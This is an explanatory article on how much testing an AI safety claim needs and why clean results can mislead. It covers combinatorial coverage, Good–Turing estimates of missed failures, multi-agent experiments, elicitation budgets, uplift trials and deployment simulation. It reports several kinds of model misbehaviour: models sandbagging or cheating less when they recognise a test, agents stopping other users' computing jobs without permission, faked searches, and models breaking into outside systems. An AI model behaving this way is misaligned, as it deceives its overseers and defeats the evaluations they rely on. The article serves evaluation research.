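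Evaluators can do the same for a safety claim if they measure a separate rate for each kind of use. Suppose a model causes harm in 0.01% of short chats and 1% of long agent tasks. If agent tasks are a tenth of its use, the overall rate is about 0.11%. If they grow to half, the rate rises to about 0.5%, even though the model has not changed. A developer therefore has to update the calculation as people find new uses for the product, but weighting cannot account for a kind of use that nobody tested.

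### What differs between uses

At least eight factors could change how a model behaves or how much harm it can do:

- the domain of harm, such as biology, hacking or fraud
- the user's skill
- the user's intent
- the language
- the length of the conversation
- the tools the model can use, such as a browser or a code editor
- its permissions, such as whether it can spend money or change files
- the other AI agents it deals with

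The Frontier Model Forum classifies safety evaluations by method as well as by purpose. The methods are benchmarks, red-teaming exercises (in which testers act as attackers) and controlled trials with human participants, such as uplift studies. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but they include only the situations their designers thought of. Red teams can discover new situations, which evaluators can then test more systematically.

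This taxonomy is useful for checking that a test programme includes different kinds of evidence, but it does not specify which situations to test. A developer could run every type of evaluation in it using only short English conversations without tools. The Forum does recommend repeating safeguard tests after a developer trains the model further, gives it a new tool or builds it into a larger system.

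### Testing combinations

If each of the eight factors has just five possible values, there are 5<sup>8</sup> = 390,625 combinations. Ruling out a 1% harm rate in each would take 299 clean trials per combination, or about 117 million in total.

Software engineers have the same problem with programs that have many settings. Their usual answer is combinatorial testing, which covers every combination of a few factors at a time instead of every combination of all of them. With three factors that have two values each, for example, there are eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough to cover every pair of values:

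| Test | Language | Tools | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | No | Short |
| 2 | English | Yes | Long |
| 3 | Swahili | No | Long |
| 4 | Swahili | Yes | Short |

These tests would find a fault that appears whenever the model uses tools in a long conversation, but would miss one that appears only when the conversation is also in Swahili.

The savings grow quickly with the number of factors. Eight factors form 28 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, for a total of 700. A single test covers 28 of these, so covering all 700 takes at least 25 tests. The minimum is slightly higher, because 25 tests can cover every pair for at most six factors with five values each. Covering every combination of values for any three factors takes at least 125 tests, and for any six factors at least 15,625. In general, the number of tests is roughly proportional to *v<sup>t</sup>* log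 *n*, for *n* factors with *v* values each and combinations of *t* factors, so it grows much faster with the size of the combinations than with the number of factors.

The method works well if most faults involve only a few factors. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, collects evidence on this from several kinds of software. The table gives the percentage of failures that required no more than the stated number of factors.

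| Software | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | 6 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% |

Testing every pair of factors would have missed between 3% and 38% of these failures, but none took more than six factors to trigger. NIST's web page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", though it acknowledges that they do not guarantee finding every defect.

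It would be risky to assume that language model failures also involve few factors. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that software failures do because programmers write few complicated conditions. In a sample of aviation software, 74% of the branching statements depended on a single variable and 94% on at most two. A language model's answer can depend on everything in its input rather than on branches a programmer wrote, so this explanation gives no reason to expect its failures to be simple.

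Some language model failures are simple, such as published jailbreaks that put a request into the past tense or another language. But the incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems seem to have required at least three conditions: a hacking task, a statement that the setting was a simulation, and a working internet connection. Tests that covered every pair of these conditions could easily have left out the combination of all three. Kuhn and colleagues also expect the failures that remain after testing to involve more factors, because testing removes the simpler ones first. Safety training may have the same effect, which would make the rule least reliable for the models that developers have tested most.

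Because a language model's output is random, testing it takes more trials. A conventional program usually fails every time it is given the faulty combination, so one test is enough to find the fault. If a language model fails 1% of the time under some pair of conditions, a single test misses the problem 99% of the time. Running each of 25 tests 299 times takes 7,475 trials, which is still far fewer than 117 million. But each value of a condition also covers countless different inputs. A paraphrase can make a harmful answer far more likely, as it did with Phi-4, and most test designs would put both wordings in the same category.

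Researchers already use combinatorial methods to test AI. *TestifAI* (2026), a framework for testing deep learning systems, says the method assumes that most failures involve few factors. *STELLAR* (2026), which searches for failures in applications built on language models, uses four-way combinations as a baseline because covering every combination is infeasible. Wiesbrock objects that a combinatorial test set ignores how often each situation occurs, so its results do not give a valid failure rate for real use. Such a set can still be an efficient way to look for faults, so a developer can use one set to look for dangerous combinations and another, drawn from real use, to estimate how often harm occurs.

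### Limiting the claim to stated conditions

A developer can limit a safety claim to fewer situations instead of testing more of them. Engineers who build automated vehicles specify an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work. These might be certain kinds of road, speeds up to a limit, and daylight without snow. The safety claim then covers only those conditions, and the vehicle has to stop or hand over control when it leaves them.

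Wiesbrock describes such a domain for automated trains. The engineer first lists what a train can meet, including types of track, signals, weather, road crossings and people. The engineer then estimates how common each condition is and how the conditions depend on one another, since snow, for example, is more likely in winter. A computer can then draw test cases in realistic proportions. These cases reflect both the range and the mix of situations, but only if the list is complete and the estimated frequencies are about right.

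General-purpose models fit this approach badly. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and its behaviour changes with the prompt, further training and the software around it. A company that builds a product on another firm's model may not control when that model changes. Listing everything people might ask a chatbot is also much harder than listing everything a train might meet on a track.

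A developer can still use technical means to restrict some factors, including tools, permissions, conversation length and contact with other agents. Fixing two of the eight factors at one value each reduces the 390,625 combinations to 15,625. A claim about a coding agent that has no internet access and can edit only one folder is therefore much easier to test than a claim about the same model in general. The developer has much less control over users' skill and intent, although it can check who they are before giving them access.

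The narrower claim holds only while the restrictions work, and they can fail, as they did when Anthropic's hacking tests ran with internet access by mistake. A developer that relies on a restriction therefore has to test the restriction too, and expand its evaluations before relaxing it.

### Estimating what the tests missed

With Good–Turing estimation, evaluators can use the failures they have found to estimate how many they have missed. *STADS* (2018) applied this method to fuzzing, in which a computer generates huge numbers of inputs for a program to find ones that make it fail.

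The evaluator sorts the failures into types and counts the types that occurred exactly once. If there are *s* of them in *n* independent trials, then

estimated chance that the next trial shows a new type of failure = *s* / *n*

Suppose 2,000 test conversations produce 30 failures of 12 types, and seven of those types occur only once. The estimated rate of failures of types the tests missed is 7/2,000, or 0.35%. Even if the developer fixed all 12 types without causing new problems, about one conversation in 286 would still show a failure of a missed type.

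This works because each of the 2,000 conversations can be treated as if it came after the other 1,999. Seven of them each contain a type of failure found in none of the others, so an evaluator who had seen all the others would still have found that type new. The next conversation should therefore reveal a new type of failure with a probability of about 7 in 2,000.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, propose using the estimate to decide when software is ready for release. The estimate is an upper bound only on average. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common bugs and 50 user reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true figure 7.7%. In any single run, the estimate had only a 57% chance of being at least as high as the true figure, so a developer should not treat it as a 95% confidence limit.

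*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee for the method that holds however common or rare the types are. With 95% confidence, the error after *N* trials is at most

1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / *N*)

For 2,000 trials, the worst-case error is about 11 percentage points, which is too large to be useful for an estimate of 0.35%. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 26 million trials. The typical error is much smaller. Treating the seven single failures as an ordinary random count gives a rough range of 0.14% to 0.72%.

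The estimate also depends on how finely the evaluator divides failures into types. If all 30 failures count as different types, it rises to 1.5%, and if they all count as one type, it falls to zero. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) reports a similar effect in a study of how well a dataset covered the conditions in which people use wearable sensors. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement to 14 basic activities produced 78 categories and increased the share of use that fell into categories with too few examples. With even finer categories, about 95% of use fell into categories with fewer than five examples. Evaluators should therefore define the types before they see the results, ideally so that one fix would deal with all the failures of a type.

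If there are no failures, the formula gives an estimate of zero, which is far too optimistic. *STADS* avoids this by counting kinds of program behaviour instead of failures. An AI evaluator could similarly count kinds of task. If 2,000 clean conversations include 40 kinds of task that appeared only once, there is about a 2% chance that the next conversation will involve a kind that the tests never included, and the clean result is little evidence that the model won't fail there.

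Good–Turing estimation cannot correct for a bad choice of test cases. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that the same formula estimates the risk to users when the reports come from users, but only a fuzzer's chance of finding something new when the inputs come from a fuzzer. If the inputs come from a fixed jailbreak generator, the estimate covers only new failures from that generator. Real attackers look for whatever the developer has missed, so they will probably find new failures more often than estimated. The estimate also doesn't measure how serious the next new failure will be.

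### Groups of agents

Existing tests may cover the presence of other agents less well than any other factor. Developers mostly evaluate one model at a time, but companies increasingly use teams of agents, and agents that work for different people now share calendars, code and computing power.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gave the same work to a single agent and to a team of nine copies of the same model. One copy was the project manager and divided the work among the other eight, which were coders. In the basic version, the coders could not message each other. The study tested five Anthropic models, usually about 30 times in each arrangement.

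One programming task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because catching 95% of cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The other programming task was to recommend news articles, and the agents had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting views.

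Teams usually scored lower on safety than single agents, but the gap varied widely. The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer could not have predicted either gap from single-agent tests or from the gap on the other task. In another experiment, agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some with ethically dubious requests. Teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote clearly less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but the gap was smaller for most of the other models.

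Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. Differences in these behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. Part of the evidence comes from transcripts labelled by another Claude model, which had access to the outcome of each run. The explanation also worked less well for the news task.

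Adding a group chat or having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification. These results cover only Claude models and tasks that force a trade-off, and they use the single agent's choice as the standard. They show that a safety claim based on a single agent may fail when the same model works in a team, but not that teams are generally unsafe.

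In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different users. They built 77 scenarios in four settings, where the agents shared a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. In each scenario, they compared one coordinator acting for everyone with a team of agents, one per user, that could communicate with each other. They usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

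The table shows average results for two models. Scores for the computing budget and code queue are percentages of the best achievable value. Clinic scores are the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs.

| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
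| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

When handling group orders and bookings, coordinators honoured one user's special request about twice as often as teams did. Some of these requests concerned safety, such as asking to eat early because of a medication schedule.

Some of the failures could not have appeared in a test of one agent with one user. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. As teams grew from four to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, an agent often placed the order before reading another agent's message about the special request.

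Different settings needed different remedies. A team lead helped agents share a computing budget, but letting only a lead place group orders made almost no difference. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages worked much better. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. The gap is therefore avoidable when using several agents, but a developer has to test each setting to find out what closes it.

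A group's result can change even when the individual prompts do not. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), researchers gave groups of nine agents prompts that each contained a number. All nine agents in a group received the same number in one condition and different numbers in the other, but across all the groups, the two conditions used the same prompts. Groups of the model Sol averaged 5.12 completions when the numbers matched and 7.25 when they differed. Testing the prompts on one agent at a time could not have revealed this difference.

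Larger populations can fail because all the agents make the same reasonable choice. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. Adding a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip made the agents crowd onto one road and raised the average journey from 64 minutes to 95. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. Ezaki and colleagues conclude that evaluators should test whole populations when agents share resources.

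Such tests take a lot of compute. Running 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* once each with a team of Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens. Running each scenario 299 times, enough to rule out a 1% harm rate in each, would take about a trillion tokens.

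## Whether a clean result shows what the model can and will do

A clean result can mislead even when evaluators ran enough trials and chose the right situations. They may not have tried hard enough to bring out an ability the model has, or the model may have behaved differently because it was in a test. More trials of the same kind would not fix either problem.

### Drawing out the model's full ability

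Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Suppose a model fails to turn a known software flaw into a working exploit. Before concluding that it lacks the ability, evaluators can do five things:

1. Improve the prompt, with clearer instructions and worked examples, and check that the model is failing at the task rather than refusing to do it.
2. Add tools, such as a command line, and a better scaffold, which is the software that passes the model's actions to a computer and returns the results.
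3. Allow more attempts, either fresh starts or revisions of the last answer, perhaps telling the model whether each answer was correct.
4. Raise the computing budget, usually a limit on the tokens the model can use in one run.
5. Train the model further on similar tasks.

Elicitation can also overstate a model's abilities. In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI asks evaluators to explain how they checked for refusals, which can hide an ability, and for shortcuts in the scoring, which can give a model credit for an ability it never showed.

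### How much extra effort changes scores

Most recent measurements concern the computing budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine, hacking and expert knowledge. On the five benchmarks outside hacking, they allowed models 5 to 30 million tokens per run (10 to 1,000 times the usual limits) and up to 999 answer submissions.

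AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that models did much better on most of the benchmarks with larger token budgets. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. About 8% of AISI's short hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. That is only about six tasks, but with a lower limit, the models would have appeared unable to solve any of them. No model completed AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones", which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

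A low token limit hides a model's ability to do the longest tasks first, because they need the most tokens. AISI estimated how long a hacking task can be, in human expert time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For the best models, the estimate was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate is shaky because the longest task in AISI's narrow hacking suite takes 12 hours. But another recent model's estimate rose from about 40 minutes to four hours, well within the range of the tasks.

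As a test's token budget grows, each extra token reveals less about what the model can do. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. If each doubling added three points, raising a score from 40% to 55% would take 32 times as many tokens.

A model's price can also distort its result when a test limits spending. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of complete hacking tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 11.0% of tasks with a limit of $5 each and 19.2% with $10. The model was expensive, and more than half of its runs stopped at the cost limit. If the price per token halved, an attacker could get the same improvement without spending more, so a clean result at a fixed cost can go out of date even if the model doesn't change.

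Bigger budgets do not help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model in AISI's tests stopped improving within the usual budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports almost no benefit from doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. AISI's pattern predicts only a small gain from a single doubling, so this is a weak test of it. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench rose with spending, but on a set of defensive security tasks Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score with about a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit. If so, low budgets are especially likely to understate hacking ability.

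If each fresh attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, five attempts have a 41% chance of at least one success. McFadyen and colleagues found that more attempts helped on all five benchmarks where they studied the effect. Fresh attempts worked best on question-and-answer benchmarks and worst on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment, such as a terminal. Feedback also helps. *CyberGym-E2E* gave agents a summary of their failed first attempt and some targeted advice, which raised success rates by five to seven percentage points. Real attackers often get feedback automatically, because they can see whether an exploit worked.

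Further training can reveal abilities that prompts do not. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues had one team train models to underperform on purpose under certain conditions. Prompts did not reliably restore the hidden ability, but training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently did. Evaluators therefore need permission to train a model before making a strong claim about what it cannot do.

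### Why testing gives no upper limit

A model's best test score is a lower limit on its ability, which is the best score it could reach with any method, including tools and prompts that nobody has invented yet. Trying another method can raise this limit but never lower it.

Testers get some reassurance when scores stop rising as the token budget grows, and AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" on that basis. But the test itself may cause the plateau. McFadyen and colleagues point out that time limits, a cap on the number of steps or poor handling of long conversations can stop a model from using its extra tokens. They deliberately kept their own methods simple, so a skilled team working on a single benchmark would probably get higher scores.

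Evaluators may also keep token budgets low so that they can compare models. AISI uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens for some comparisons because, without it, the latest models succeed so often on the narrow hacking tasks that AISI cannot calculate how long a task they can complete. Scores under this limit understate what the models can do.

Since developers cannot find the upper limit, they add a safety margin by acting before the test score reaches the level they consider dangerous. For example, a developer might consider a model dangerous once it can reliably complete ten-hour hacking tasks, but test it with only 2.5 million tokens. If a larger budget would multiply the length of the tasks it can complete by seven, as in AISI's estimate for the best models, the developer should act once the model reliably completes tasks of about an hour and a half in the test.

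The margin also has to cover improvements between tests. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. It aimed to design tests that would trigger a warning with a sixfold margin in effective compute, so that a model could not pass the danger level between two tests.

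Some developers instead treat a model as dangerous when they can't rule out that it is. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against misuse for biological weapons without having established that the model needed them. This approach takes less testing than determining whether the model is dangerous, but it works only if the protections are good enough and the developer accepts the delay.

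The size of a margin remains a judgement, because nobody can measure how much better attackers will be at using a model a year after its release. Past models are an imperfect guide, and a margin that was wide enough for them may be too narrow for newer models, which gain more from extra computing. AISI found that, over the past year, the length of hacking task that the best models could handle grew about 60% faster when it tested them with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

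### Trials with people

The risk of misuse depends only partly on whether a model can answer hard questions, because a person still has to do the work. Researchers can directly test how much the model helps that person by running a human uplift trial, in which they randomly assign people to work with or without the model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest such trials. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Of the 77 people who could use AI models as well as the internet, 5.2% completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of the 76 who had only the internet.

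These percentages represent four and five people. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points in favour of the internet group to six points in favour of the AI group. With groups of this size, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the completion rate to about 22%, more than three times the rate without it. Detecting a doubling would have taken about 320 people in each group.

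The individual tasks give more information because more people completed them. The AI group did better on four of the five, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval (a Bayesian range of plausible values) of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

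The trial's result also doesn't cover trained biologists or people with more than a summer to work. The models dated from mid-2025, so a developer cannot use the result to support a claim about a model released in late 2026. Still, models had matched or beaten experts on written biology tests by mid-2025, and the trial shows that such scores can greatly exaggerate how much a model helps a beginner in the lab.

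### How often models recognise a test

A model that recognises it is being tested might hide a dangerous skill or avoid harmful actions that it would take elsewhere. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can make tests of ability as well as tests of behaviour unreliable, according to *Evaluation Awareness* by IAPS, a policy research institute.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They showed a separate copy of the OpenAI model a full transcript and asked whether it came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and more broadly for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model. The simulated conversations in the table are tests that the researchers made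 from real conversations.

| Source of transcript | Classified as a test when asked | Stated awareness of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

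When asked, GPT-5.2 could recognise essentially every traditional test, often from obvious features such as exam-style questions. But in alignment tests, it mentioned being tested in its written reasoning in at most about a quarter of runs. A model's written reasoning is therefore a poor guide to whether it could recognise a test, although a model that could may not always do so, or act on it.

A model can become aware that it is being tested without anyone training it to. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined part of its o3 model's training, before any safety training. During reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning does not fully explain the rise, because in at least one of the tests metagaming increased while the reasoning stayed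 about the same length.

The trend since then is less clear. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI and found that it stated awareness of being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast, a news site. The newer model may recognise fewer tests or mention them less. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research also found the ability to recognise tests in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

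### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Some of the best evidence that awareness of being tested affects results comes from experiments on models' internal activity. Anthropic's system card (the report a developer publishes with a model) for a successor to Claude Opus 4.5 describes one, in a passage reproduced in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. When Anthropic suppressed a pattern of activity associated with being in a test, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. Suppressing other patterns, including random ones, had much smaller effects, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the result.

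The increase was moderate, and even with the pattern suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally did. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes similar results for Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed patterns related to fake or suspicious content, the model said less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more.

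A simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested and check whether its behaviour changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 11 November 2026) reports such an experiment, using a honeypot task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

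This result is tentative, since it comes from a couple of days' work on one task, and the author chose the line that seemed most likely to have an effect. But other runs support it. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs across the author's honeypots, a third of the rate of the next best model, but it did cheat when the author gave it an ordinary programming task with a flaw in the scoring. The author's impression was that it lies and exploits weak scoring about as often as Claude Opus 5.5 when the task does not look like a honeypot. A low rate in honeypots may therefore partly reflect how easily a model recognises them. The same caution applies to GPT-6 Astra's rate of zero in OpenAI's honeypots.

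In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved its success rate in opposite directions. The gaps between tests and real use were largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong.

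The two findings may be compatible, because the line in the Fable experiment also revealed part of the test's purpose. If a model acts on its guess about what the evaluators want, awareness of being tested can make its results too good or too bad. A developer cannot assume that its own tests overstate risk just because the models in one study did worse in tests.

If a model misbehaves a fifth as often in tests as in real use because it recognises them, which is roughly the effect on Fable 5.2, a developer needs five times as many clean trials to support the same claim. But if the model recognises every test and so never misbehaves in one, no number of clean trials is enough.

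Experiments so far, mostly in artificial scenarios, have shown that a model's awareness of being tested can change its rate of misbehaviour, sometimes severalfold. They have not shown that any released model is concealing a plan to cause serious harm once testing ends. That remains a conjecture, and it will be hard to refute with the same tests.

### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. It is especially a problem for claims that a model cannot do something, because a model that hides a skill gets the same low score as one that lacks it.

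OpenAI tested o3 for sandbagging by giving it questions along with information that a high score would stop its release. The share of samples in which the model underperformed rose from 1.7% at the end of the training stage that OpenAI studied to 10.8% in the released version, despite the safety training in between. In a variant where a low score would stop the release, OpenAI did not see the same growth in awareness during training, which suggests that the model was responding to the incentive.

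The scenario strongly encourages sandbagging, and evaluators do not normally tell a model about such consequences in real tests of dangerous abilities. A model that underperforms in a tenth of samples would also have trouble hiding a skill from an evaluator who runs a task many times, since a single success reveals it. A model that underperforms consistently is more worrying, and evaluators may not be able to spot one. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, the testers could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from honest ones.

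Training on a correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models' scores, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so a rise in score does not prove sandbagging. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do can use the higher score in either case. It is less certain that this training would work on a model that had learned to sandbag by itself, because researchers had trained the models in the game to sandbag.

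### Tests built from real use

One remedy is to make tests that look like ordinary use because they come from it. Williams and colleagues call their version deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
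4. Use automated graders to measure how common each known kind is, and treat the result as a forecast for the new model.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and check the forecast.

As the earlier table shows, GPT-5.2 classified simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones. The sample also has roughly the right mix of situations, which handwritten tests usually lack.

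Williams and colleagues applied the method to four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their main forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before seeing the results. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI normally uses. This comparison covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods measured.

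The method did less well against a simple forecast that the rates will not change. The method was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds but no better on average. Many of the rates had hardly changed, which favours the simple forecast, but a developer could not have known that before release.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the true rate, and the researchers attribute the biggest errors mainly to technical differences between the simulation and the real product. Until they fix these differences, a developer that relies on such a forecast should probably claim an upper limit of at least ten times the forecast, although a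 tenfold margin would still have been too small for calculator hacking.

Deployment simulation is much better at finding common misbehaviour than catastrophes. The researchers expected to notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 0.003% of conversations, which is also the limit that the rule of three gives for 100,000 clean trials. Real conversations with an old model also contain few of the requests that people will make once a new model can do more, so developers still need adversarial tests for those requests.

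Agents are harder to simulate because they read files, run programs and send requests to other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original transcript, a copy of the code, a database of past responses and read-only access to networks. They then showed pairs of real and simulated runs to a judge based on GPT-5.4. Without these aids, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. A more capable model might still notice differences that this judge missed.

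Outsiders rarely have access to a company's conversations, but they can use public ones. Forecasts based on WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data. That is surprisingly good for such old conversations, and would let an outside evaluator roughly check a developer's figures for chat, though probably not for agents.

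Developers can also build tests from past failures. After incidents with a model designed for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into adversarial tests. It found that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This finding is valuable because it connects test scores to behaviour outside the tests, but the tests start from failures that somebody noticed, so they may miss others.

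OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes how the company combines fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. It discusses evaluation awareness as a problem for the fixed tests and lists deployment simulation as one way to understand behaviour during training and use.

### What tests cannot settle

Suppressing signs of test awareness inside a model would be a more general remedy if researchers could be sure they had found the right signs. To check a measure of test awareness, they need to know how the model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that this requires data from real use, whether the measure relies on behaviour, written reasoning or internal activity. Developers can collect such data after release if the misbehaviour is mild, but they can't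 wait for it if the misbehaviour would be catastrophic.

In a test that tempts a model to falsify records, o3's rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2% at the end of the training stage OpenAI studied to 0.7% in the released version. Its rate of metagaming, or reasoning about oversight, fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight. In March 2026 OpenAI was still working on a way to tell which.

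Tests cannot separate two models that behave identically throughout testing, even if one of them would cause harm afterwards.

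## How the requirements grow with capability

Even for the part of a safety claim that tests can settle, the amount of testing depends on what the model can do. Three factors multiply to give the total:

testing effort = situations × trials per situation × cost per trial

Suppose a developer tests a model in 100 situations, runs 299 trials in each to rule out a harm rate of 1%, and pays $10 per trial. The programme costs about $300,000. The next model can do more, so the developer tests it in 200 situations. The developer also halves the tolerated harm rate, which doubles the trials needed in each situation, and pays $20 per trial because the tasks are longer. These three doublings multiply the cost by eight, to about $2.4 million.

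### How capability raises each factor

A more capable model can do more kinds of task, and each may bring a new threat model. How many situations this adds to testing depends on how many factors combine to cause a fault. Adding a ninth factor, such as whether the model can hire people, to the earlier eight would raise the number of combinations from 390,625 to nearly two million. But if every fault involves only two factors, covering all the pairs takes just a few extra tests. A developer whose model has passed a danger threshold also can no longer use the inability argument, so it has to test safeguards and behaviour that its earlier safety claims did not depend on.

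The number of trials rises when each harmful event does more damage or when people use the model more. If a regulator fixes the total harm it will tolerate in a year, the rule of three gives

clean trials needed ≈ 3 × uses per year × harm per event / tolerated harm per year

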